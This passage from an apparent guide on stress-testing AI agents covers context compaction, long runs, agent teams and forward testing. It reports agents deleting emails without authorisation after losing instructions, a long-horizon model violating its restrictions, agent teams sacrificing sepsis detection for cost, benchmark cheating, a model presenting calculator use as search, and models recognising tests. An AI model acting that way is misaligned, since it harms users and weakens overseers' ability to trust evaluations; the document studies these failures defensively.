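The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on Yue's account, including her own diagnosis of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive but wasn't sure she had found them all, so a leftover instruction could have contributed.

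An experiment modelled on the incident supports Yue's explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox, tools for reading and deleting emails, and an instruction not to act until told to. The scaffold compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30.

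The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random starts with five follow-up messages, so they are not 100 independent trials, but the difference is large. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction was the main problem but not the only one.

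### Why summaries drop rules

A summary written to help an agent continue its work usually keeps the goal, the progress and the next step. A rule about what not to do is easier to leave out because the agent can continue without it. The agent can recover many other details by rereading its files, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured this with some of the strongest models of early 2026. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary was based on the one before, so later summaries could not recover a lost rule. The scaffold's summary prompt included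 an explicit instruction to keep constraints.

For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens that compacted often enough to test, the agents' scores barely changed when the researchers triggered compaction anywhere between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. A team that watched only task performance would conclude that compaction was harmless. Salle and colleagues did find cheating in their runs, but it began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why it started.

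They also studied 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given a total of 269 constraints before the conversation was compacted into a summary. The summaries kept 81% of these constraints. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

Other experiments found heavier losses. Wang and colleagues placed instructions in long contexts, many of which were assembled from separate conversations on similar topics, and found that summaries kept an average of 17% of the instructions. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, used the instruction files of 20 working agents and the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 53% of safety rules survived one compaction and 10% survived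 five. The four later rounds kept an average of about 66% of the remaining rules, perhaps because the rules that survived the first round were easier to keep.

These rates differ too much to predict what any particular agent will lose. The loss also depends heavily on the model. In the program-building test, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Anthropic reports that its newer models are better at choosing what to remember, with accuracy on BrowseComp rising from 43% for Sonnet 4.5 to 84% for Opus 4.6 under the same compaction set-up. But BrowseComp accuracy measures whether the agent finished its task, and scores of that kind stayed steady even as summaries dropped rules.

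Most short tests never reach this limit. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, found compaction in only 4.4% of 5,319 Claude coding sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 sessions with OpenAI's Codex. Among those sessions, the top 1% had at least 12 compactions with Claude and 37 with Codex. The agents that run longest therefore lose the most context, and people are probably watching them least.

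Suppose the refund agent adds 40,000 tokens to its context each hour, and its scaffold compacts the context at 160,000 (both figures invented). Today's 2-hour runs never reach that point. Run length doubles every 3.6 months, so after one doubling the runs will last 4 hours and compaction will begin. The team's 8-hour test included compaction, but it could reveal a lost instruction only if someone gave the agent a rule at the start and later sent it a claim the rule covered. For example, the rule could be not to refund a recalled product until the supplier confirms the recall, and the claim could be for that product.

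### Keeping instructions out of the summary

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies. Marking instructions as important helped, but in one typical case it only raised the share of instructions that survived compaction from 9% to 22%. Compacting shorter contexts worked better. When contexts were compacted at 10,000 tokens, summaries kept up to about 90% of instructions in one set of conversations, but compacting earlier also means compacting more often.

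The most effective remedy was to keep instructions separate from the summary. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting instruction into a list, which the scaffold added to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of instructions. In a test where the agent had to choose between two actions, it followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing.

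Even then, the agent could ignore an instruction it still had. For an action that is hard to undo, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* suggests a dedicated tool that asks the user for confirmation. The refund agent's payment tool could block payment for a recalled product until a staff member has recorded an approval. That rule would be in the code, so a summary couldn't remove it.

Keeping a full log outside the context also helps, because it makes the loss reversible. Anthropic's managed agents keep one and can read back any part of it. But an agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to look for it. When Salle and colleagues saved the old context to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model's task score improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a test of reproducing research papers. The log is probably more useful to people who investigate afterwards than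 to the agent.

### Memory that grows

Many agents also read a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md for coding agents. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 software projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Chakrabarti cites studies showing that models follow instructions less reliably as the number grows, so adding a rule can make a model less likely to follow an older one.

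Adding an instruction is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. If nobody remembers, a maintainer could test the agent without it. But if two instructions cover the same problem, removing either one alone will seem harmless, while removing both may bring the problem back. Testing every combination of 39 instructions would take 2³⁹ tests, or about 550 billion. The chance that a maintainer would delete an instruction halved roughly every three changes to the file. Most deletions came when someone rewrote the whole file, which then began growing again.

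Chakrabarti's remedy is to put a short comment beside each instruction, visible to maintainers but not to the agent, that gives the reason for the instruction. In a simulation with 51 rounds of maintenance, files without comments ended up 211% larger than necessary, while files with comments ended up only 1.4% larger. The maintainers were AI models working on small artificial tasks, and the agents met only 44% of the hidden requirements with or without comments. The simulation is good evidence that recorded reasons make it easier to delete unneeded instructions, but weaker evidence that a shorter file makes an agent much better.

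An agent's memory of past work can also fail as it grows. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 sessions without changing the model. Some systems kept every record but still became less accurate, because similar entries crowded out the right one. The agent then seldom answered that it didn't know, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. A refund agent with this fault might quote another customer's order total in an otherwise normal reply.

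Changing the model can damage the memory too. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through some runs and compared the results with runs that kept the old one. Systems that store original records were almost unaffected. Those that repeatedly rewrite their memory could lose facts the old model had kept. In the worst case, the share of stored facts retained by a system that started with Claude Haiku 4.5 was 64 percentage points lower after the change. The loss didn't depend simply on which model was stronger, so a team should test an upgrade on a copy of the real memory.

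### Longer runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes violated its instructions or restrictions in pursuing its task. OpenAI's existing evaluations, designed for models that work for shorter periods, had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access while it wrote new tests based on the incidents and improved the safeguards.

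OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training them specifically to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. The forgetting resembles the weakening of safeguards in long chats. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* tested 12 models and found a similar pattern in shorter exchanges. Obedience to prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while obedience to positive instructions held steady.

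Longer runs are riskier even if the model's memory is perfect, because there is more time for something to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.5% chance of an unwanted action in each hour. The chance of at least one unwanted action is about 1% in a 2-hour run, 3.9% in an 8-hour run and 7.7% in a 16-hour run. A team that tested 100 two-hour runs would have a 37% chance of seeing none at all. If it then found unwanted actions in 20% of its 16-hour runs, the hourly rate would probably be rising, and the team should look for a cause such as compaction or forgotten instructions.

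Many scaffolds check an agent's actions one at a time. This assumes that a series of acceptable steps will lead to an acceptable result, which becomes a less safe assumption as runs get longer. OpenAI's new monitor looks at the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI repeated a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. It later restored limited access. OpenAI published no rates or run lengths, so outsiders can't tell at what run length the older evaluations stop being useful.

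### Several agents instead of one

A company that has tested one agent may later split the work among several. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

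The agents could not meet both the safety and cost requirements, so they had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the lowest possible average cost was (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

Agent teams of one manager and eight programmers made choices that were less safe than those of single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model that works safely in a team on one task may not do so on another, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, when the task was recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

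Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients, and less likely to fix the fault when they found it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

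Having agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. The document alone helped only modestly. It seemed to make each agent more cautious without making anyone check the finished program.

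All the models came from one supplier. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the two programming tasks so that safety conflicted with a business goal, which was low costs in one and many views in the other. They compared one agent with nine on these tasks, so the results don't show whether a gap already appears with two or three. If the refund agent's owners split its work into reading claims, checking orders and paying customers, they should make one agent responsible for the whole decision and then repeat their tests on the team, because the single agent's results no longer apply.

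### The Waymo backlog in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes send a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

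That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They handled these well at first, but as evening came and they reached more dark junctions, their requests overloaded the remote staff, according to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Cars waiting for an answer stayed stopped in the road. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

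At a January hearing, a Waymo representative told the state regulator that the company's cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo's hotline for emergency services, another human procedure, failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

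Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account. Asking for confirmation was a cautious rule for each car, but the total number of requests depended on how many cars met dark signals at once. The blackout was a sudden shock to a fleet that had grown gradually. Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many its staff could answer, so outsiders cannot calculate how much spare capacity it had before the blackout.

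The delays may also have caused further delays. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some stalled cars were blocking others, and speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo's main repair was to tell the cars about regional power cuts, so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This reduces the number of requests instead of adding staff to answer them.

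### How a queue reaches its limit

The simplest model of a queue shows why delays can appear so suddenly. Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and staff handle them in order at an average rate of 100 an hour. If λ is below 100, the mean time to clear a request, including the wait, is

T = 1 / (100 − λ) hours

At the refund agent's current 50 requests an hour, the delay is 1/50 of an hour, or 1.2 minutes. It is 6 minutes at 90 requests an hour and 60 minutes at 99, so the last 10% increase in requests makes the delay ten times longer.

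Requests double every 6 months, so they will reach 90 an hour in about 5.1 months and 99 in about 5.9. In the first five months, the delay grows by less than 5 minutes, which few customers would notice. It then grows by almost an hour in about 25 days. A manager who tracks the number of requests can see the limit approaching from the start, instead of relying on the delay alone and having very little time to hire anyone.

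The model treats the whole staff as one very fast reviewer. Ten real reviewers who each handle 10 cases an hour take 6 minutes per case, even with no queue. The formula also gives a long-run average, which the queue would take hundreds of hours to settle at with 99 requests an hour. In practice, the delay would rise more slowly and less regularly, but still much faster than the number of requests.

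Above 100 requests an hour, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. If a faulty product brings 250 requests in one hour, staff will handle 100 and leave 150 waiting. How quickly they clear that backlog depends on their spare capacity, which looks wasteful on an ordinary day. If demand then returns to 50 an hour, they can also handle 50 waiting requests an hour and clear the backlog in 3 hours. If demand returns to 90, clearing it takes 15 hours.

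The company should decide in advance what happens when the queue is too long. Holding a refund until the next day is annoying but easy to put right. It is worse if staff start approving cases without reading them, which keeps the queue short and makes the procedure look healthy. A short queue is a bad sign if requests are rising while the time spent on each case is falling.

### Auditing the beliefs

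An audit starts by writing down, for each part of the scaffold and each human procedure, what has to be true for it to work. For the refund agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Part | Belief behind it | If the belief is false | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the refund rules every ten messages | The model forgets the rules | Wasted tokens | Remove the reminder and rerun the 200 test cases |
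| Cap on each payment | The agent pays each claim once | Overpayment without an alarm | Submit a claim above the cap and add up all the payments |
| Compaction at 160,000 tokens | The summary keeps staff instructions | The agent breaks a rule it no longer has | Give a rule, force five compactions, then submit a claim that the rule forbids |
| Staff approval of doubtful cases | Fewer than 100 requests arrive in an hour | A long queue or unread approvals | Run a drill with 120 requests an hour |
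| Separate agents for each step | One of them checks the whole decision | A wrong refund that no agent examined | Plant an error that is visible only when two steps are compared |

The team can remove a part that only saves effort and see whether results get worse. An engineer at Anthropic tried this on a scaffold for building complete applications. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse but didn't show which parts had mattered, so the engineer then removed one part at a time. Dividing the work into short stages was no longer necessary with Claude Opus 4.6, which built software coherently for over two hours without them. A planning step was still useful, because without it the agent built applications with fewer features.

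That scaffold also had a separate agent that checked the finished work. This agent had become unnecessary on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still found real faults on harder ones. If the refund team tests removing a check only on easy claims, it may discard one that difficult claims need.

Removing parts one at a time can also mislead when two parts do the same job, because each can seem unnecessary while the other is in place. For example, the refund agent may have the rules in both its opening instructions and its regular reminders. After a series of removals, the team should therefore rerun all its tests on the remaining scaffold.

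Protective parts need a different test. A cap that has never blocked a payment may be unnecessary, or the agent may never have tried to exceed it. Removing the cap for a week without losses would not show which is true. The team should leave it in place and use a test system with no real money to create the situation the cap is meant to stop. If the cap fails there, the team should look for a protection that depends less on the model's behaviour, as Anthropic did with its access keys.

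The team has to repeat the audit whenever it changes a model, even one that only writes summaries. Salle and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries for larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced research papers about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. A company that had tested this cheaper setup with Opus and later switched its main model to GPT-5.4 would have lost more than a quarter of the new model's score without changing how it produced summaries.

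## Testing the whole system under future conditions

Two parts of a system can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Suppose the invented refund agent gets a temporary key to the payment system when it sends a case to staff, and the key expires after 30 minutes. In the queue model described earlier, the share of approvals that take longer than that is

share = e^(−(100 − λ) / 2)

where λ is the number of requests an hour. At today's 50 requests an hour, the share is practically zero. It is 0.7% at 90 requests and 8% at 95, although staff can handle 100. A test of the key would pass, and so would a drill that checked whether staff could keep up with 95 requests. Even a test of the complete agent would pass at today's load. To find this fault, the team has to test the whole system at a future load.

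### How Y2K teams moved the clock forward

GAO's November 1998 testing guide set out four levels of testing. Unit tests check one piece of software, and integration tests check whether several pieces work together. System acceptance tests check a complete system using operational data. End-to-end tests check all the systems that support one important task, including outside partners' systems.

GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) gives the example of a soldier ordering ammunition, which might involve separate systems for supply, transport and purchasing. The North American air defence command identified 65 systems it needed to detect and assess an attack, then tested them together. Faults are easier to locate in a unit test than in a test like this, where they could be in any of the 65 systems or between two of them, so it makes sense to do the smaller tests first. But this leaves the largest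 tests until last, and with less than seven months left, 245 of the Defense Department's 2,038 mission-critical systems were still not ready for 2000.

GAO advised agencies to use an isolated test facility with duplicate databases, so that false dates could not corrupt real records. Some companies set aside part of a mainframe for testing. Others, such as Appleton Papers, planned to use their disaster-recovery sites, according to Computerworld's *Will Year 2000 Projects Pass the Test?*.

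The computer maker Digital published a procedure for testing its OpenVMS operating system with future dates. Testers first checked that no software licence would expire during the test, made a full backup and disconnected the machine from the network. They also shut down the programs that keep clocks synchronised, because these could reset the test machine to the real date or spread the false date to other machines. They then ran the clock through several date changes, including the end of 1999 and 29 February 2000. Digital advised them to keep the clock before 19 January 2038, when they would reach a different limit. Afterwards they restored the original disks.

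A false clock is a tool that intercepts a program's request for the date and returns a different one. ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) recommends such tools as much simpler than moving the system clock, which caused problems with licences and passwords and required testers to coordinate. But a false clock affects only the programs whose requests it intercepts, so a test that uses one can miss a fault in the operating system or in another machine.

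GAO expected formal testing to find only 80% to 90% of software errors, so it wanted acceptance tests finished by autumn 1999, leaving time to repair the rest.

### A forward test for an AI agent

The first step is to choose a date far enough ahead to cover the time until the next forward test plus the time a repair would take. If the refund team tests every six months and needs four months to hire reviewers, it has to test for conditions at least ten months ahead, and twelve months would leave a small margin.

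The team then projects each quantity in the register to that date:

| Drifting quantity | Now | In 12 months | Limit or stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approvals | 50 an hour | 200 an hour | Staff capacity of 100 an hour |
| Run length | 2 hours | 20 hours | Tested to 8 hours |
| Conversation length | 30 messages | 60 messages | Tested to 120 messages |
| Largest refund | $800 | $840 | Training maximum of $1,000 |

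The team should include the planned repair in the test, such as enough reviewers for 250 cases an hour, because it already knows that staff who can handle 100 an hour will not handle 200. It can then find out whether the rest of the system works with that many reviewers. Run length needs the most attention because the projected 20 hours is far beyond anything the team has tried. It is also the least certain projection. If run length doubled every 3 months instead of every 3.6, it would reach 32 hours.

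Next, the team builds a copy of the system with a test payment account and moves the date in the prompt, the order dates, the delivery records and the key expiry dates forward by the same amount. If the team changed only the prompt, to a date in December 2027, and the newest order was from December 2026, every purchase would look at least a year old and the agent would probably refuse every return. Moving the dates by 364 days, which is exactly 52 weeks, keeps every order on the same day of the week. A rented model's servers will keep the real date, so the team should look for conflicting dates in the logs.

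Finally, the team runs the same 200 refund cases twice in this copy, first with today's values and then with the projected ones. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, something in the changed conditions caused the fall. The team can then return one quantity at a time to its present value and see which change restores the accuracy. If none does, two or more quantities may each be enough to cause the fall, and the team can instead start from today's values and raise them one at a time.

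### Long unattended runs

In a soak test, a team runs a system without restarting it and checks whether memory use, open connections, delays or errors grow. The refund agent's soak test should last at least 20 hours, and the team should record the agent's decisions by the hour, because an average over the whole run could hide a decline near the end.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, most of them now old, on using a tool to follow a hidden chain one step at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every attempt at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of attempts at 8 steps, and 13% at 16. Newer models can work for much longer, but a team still can't assume that a system that works well for 8 hours will work well for 20.

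Simulated time makes long tests faster. *The Agent Board* (2026) lists several benchmarks for long runs. One of them, Gaia2, has an event clock and a tool for waiting that let hours of simulated time pass in minutes. In another, Vending-Bench, one agent runs a simulated business for more than 20 million tokens. At 40,000 tokens an hour, the refund agent would take 500 hours to add 20 million tokens to its context. But simulated time doesn't speed up counters in the underlying machine, so a fault like the one in the Mac's network clock would still take 49.7 real days to appear unless testers started the counter near its limit.

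Long simulations can also show how early mistakes build up. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each run a startup for a simulated year, with a growing payroll and some clients who acted in bad faith. Only three consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. A bad hiring decision might do little harm in a one-month test but ruin the company by the end of the year.

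When an agent keeps a memory between sessions, the soak test should cover many sessions. Such a test need not be expensive, since Zhu and colleagues fitted 50 sessions into about 122,000 tokens and 200 into about 444,000. They also found that agents were less accurate when they needed a stored fact for a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", than when asked for the fact directly, so direct questions make an agent's memory look better than it is. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing fact. The refund team should therefore test the agent by having it settle a claim that depends on an old agreement with the customer, rather than by asking it what the agreement was.

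If the agent fails, two more runs can help locate the fault. In the first, testers give the agent the right records from its own memory. If it then answers correctly, the search is probably at fault. If it still fails, they run it again with the original conversation. A correct answer this time suggests that the memory never stored the fact properly, while another failure suggests that the model can't use the fact even when it has it.

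### Replaying real sessions and multiplying the load

Invented test cases tend to leave out things that real customers do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

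When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that no rate would change, partly because many rates hardly changed. Replay is therefore most useful when behaviour is about to change.

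A replayed conversation is only as long as the original, so the refund team has to lengthen it. No customer has yet written 60 messages, but some have probably contacted the company twice about the same order. Joining one customer's two conversations gives a longer one with real wording and contradictions.

The team also has to decide what the agent's tools will return. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two options: giving the new model the tool results recorded in the original session, or rerunning the session on live systems. Recorded results make it easy to compare two models, but they don't cover anything the new model looks up that the old one didn't. A copy of the order system can answer new requests without putting real customers' money at risk.

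To test load, the team can replay many sessions at once. Repeating the same short prompt fails to capture the variety of real agent work, according to *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026). Running hundreds of long sessions on a large model is expensive, and a small model may stop early or get stuck in a loop. *AgentReplay* (2026) avoids both problems by recording long sessions with a capable model and then having a small model process the same text. This tests how the serving software handles growing contexts, but not whether the agent makes good decisions.

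Load tests matter because agents share resources. Suppose each copy of the refund agent makes 20 order lookups a minute, and the database accepts at most 1,000 a minute. One agent uses 2% of that capacity, so 50 agents use all of it. If agents retry refused lookups, they add load when the database is already full. The team should test both staggered and simultaneous starts, since a restart after an outage could bring every agent back at once.

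### Testing on past data

Since next year's data doesn't exist yet, a team can treat an earlier date as the present. It trains or tunes a model on data up to that date, tests it on each later period separately and plots the decline in performance. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) does this with loans, using a cutoff at the end of 2009 and a separate test for each year from 2010 to 2018.

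*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that tests models on data from after their training period. It uses five datasets, including satellite images, hospital records and news headlines. In one task, a model learned to identify the sex of students in American yearbook photographs from before 1970 and was then tested on later ones. Across the benchmark, performance fell by an average of 20% between the training period and later periods, and none of the 13 existing methods that Yao and colleagues tried closed the gap. They chose only datasets where performance dropped substantially, so the 20% average is not an estimate of the typical decline.

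A decline may also mean that the data became harder, as *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out. To separate the two causes, the team needs a second model trained on more recent data. Suppose a model trained on data up to 2023 scores 92% on cases from 2023 and 84% on cases from 2026, while a model trained on data up to 2026 scores 86% on the 2026 cases. The old model's age then explains only about 2 of the 8 points. *Drift Happens* (2026) arranges such results in a grid, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period, so readers can make this comparison for any pair of periods.

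In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) made a similar comparison by training a separate small language model on each year of web text. The extra error from training and testing on different years grew smoothly with the gap between them. It was larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older, so a test on old data will tend to underestimate future errors.

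They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated sets of tasks, such as answering medical questions and classifying patents. The older a test result was, the worse it predicted the next year's performance. Predictions based only on the latest year's score had an average error about a third lower than predictions based on the average of all earlier years. Scores didn't always fall. GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting the citations in more recent scientific papers.

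The refund team could tune its prompts and examples on cases up to the end of 2025 and test the agent on cases from each quarter of 2026. If the model's own training data extend past 2025, they may already include information about later products and prices, and the decline in performance will look too small. A test on past data can also show only the effects of changes that have already happened.

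### Testing combinations

The expiring payment key causes trouble only when the system is busy. Changing one quantity at a time, as in the tests for learned limits, could miss many faults of this kind. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of quantities, and five quantities at four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 settings.

A pairwise design covers every pair of values in far fewer tests. Here is one for three quantities at two levels, which would otherwise need eight tests:

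| Test | Hour of the run | Conversation | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 30 messages | Quiet |
| 2 | 1st | 60 messages | Busy |
| 3 | 20th | 30 messages | Busy |
| 4 | 20th | 60 messages | Quiet |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. Five quantities with four levels each form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 combinations to cover. One test covers 10 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a standard design covers them all in 16.

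NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains why this works well. In studies between 1999 and 2004, NIST, the US standards agency, found that one or two conditions caused most software failures and nearly all involved six or fewer. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, about 40% of one web server's failures depended on a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% depended on a pair of values. Tests of all pairs could therefore have missed the remaining 30%. These figures come from conventional software, and learned limits may involve more conditions at once.

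The small table also leaves out a long conversation in the 20th hour of a busy day, which the team expects to happen. The team should always add a test with every quantity at its projected value, or arrange the design to include one.

One run per setting may be enough for conventional software, which usually fails every time under the same conditions, but an agent may fail only sometimes. If a combination of conditions causes a failure in 20% of runs, the team needs to test each setting 14 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That takes 224 runs for 16 settings, compared with 14,336 for all 1,024.

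### What a clean result supports

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n clean runs is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. A 1% failure rate could mean 100 wrong decisions in every 10,000 claims, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm those decisions would cause.

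The runs must be independent. Suppose the team makes 300 runs by repeating 20 conversations 15 times each. If the agent tends to handle the same conversation in the same way, the team has evidence from closer to 20 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate could be as high as 14%. If the team spreads 300 runs over the 16 settings of a pairwise design, each setting gets about 19 runs, so its failure rate could still be about 15%.

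The checker also has to detect failures. If it catches only 80% of wrong refunds, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If it can't detect a certain kind of wrong refund, 300 clean runs provide no evidence about that kind. The result applies only to conditions like those tested.

Even large tests will usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. For risks this rare and serious, a team should create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample.

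### How forward tests can mislead

Simulated parts can hide a fault, as the software models of Ariane 5's inertial units did. A similar problem caused the largest error in Williams and colleagues' predictions for GPT-5.4. They predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations in the test environment. The rates should have matched those in real use, so any difference had to come from the environment. Without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The refund team can make the same check by running today's agent under today's conditions in the test copy and comparing the results with its live records.

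In one test for coding agents, a language model imitated the agent's tools, and a second model tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could use the original session along with a matching copy of the code and other records.

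Artificially long inputs may be harder or easier than real ones. Mittal gave models the same tasks in three forms: one instruction per message with the full history, the same messages with a shortened history, and all the instructions in a single prompt. Models did best with the full history at every length. With a shortened history, success fell faster as tasks got longer. With a single prompt, success started lower than with the full history but fell at about the same rate. A tester who packed a long conversation into one prompt would therefore have underestimated these models. The refund team can check its method at 30 messages, where it has real conversations to compare with artificial ones. If the agent does much better or worse on the artificial ones, the results at 60 messages are unreliable too.

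Models can often recognize when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions, it labeled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but also 5.4% of real conversations. It labeled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real conversations.

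A model that can recognise a test when asked may also behave differently in one. The refund team can mix test sessions with real ones and ask a separate copy of the model to sort them. Both sets should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that differences in writing style between models distorted the scores. If the copy can pick out the tests, its explanations may reveal which clues it used. A forward test adds another clue if the prompt gives a date in 2027 but a web search returns nothing newer than 2026.

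The projection may be wrong or incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that replayed traffic leaves out requests the old system turned away and can't show how people will change their behaviour in response to the new one. The paper recommends testing on data from a later period that nobody used during development, then running the new version alongside the old one before gradually giving it real work.

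The team can also check its forecasting by projecting last year's register to today and comparing the result with what happened. If the projected longest conversation was 45 messages and the actual figure is 30, the assumed growth rate was too high. A missing row is more serious because the test would have left out that change entirely. For example, if the company has started selling in France and a quarter of its customers now write in French, a test in English could have passed without covering them.

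## Watching the margin, repairing and declaring limits

A forward test covers the conditions a team expects, but real conditions may change faster than that. So between tests, the team has to keep comparing each drifting quantity with the highest value tested, as well as counting errors.

### When to raise the alarm

An alarm has to leave enough time for the repair. If the repair takes R months and the quantity doubles every D months, the quantity will grow by a factor of 2^(R/D) before the repair is ready. With L as the limit, the alarm level is

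A = L / 2^(R/D)

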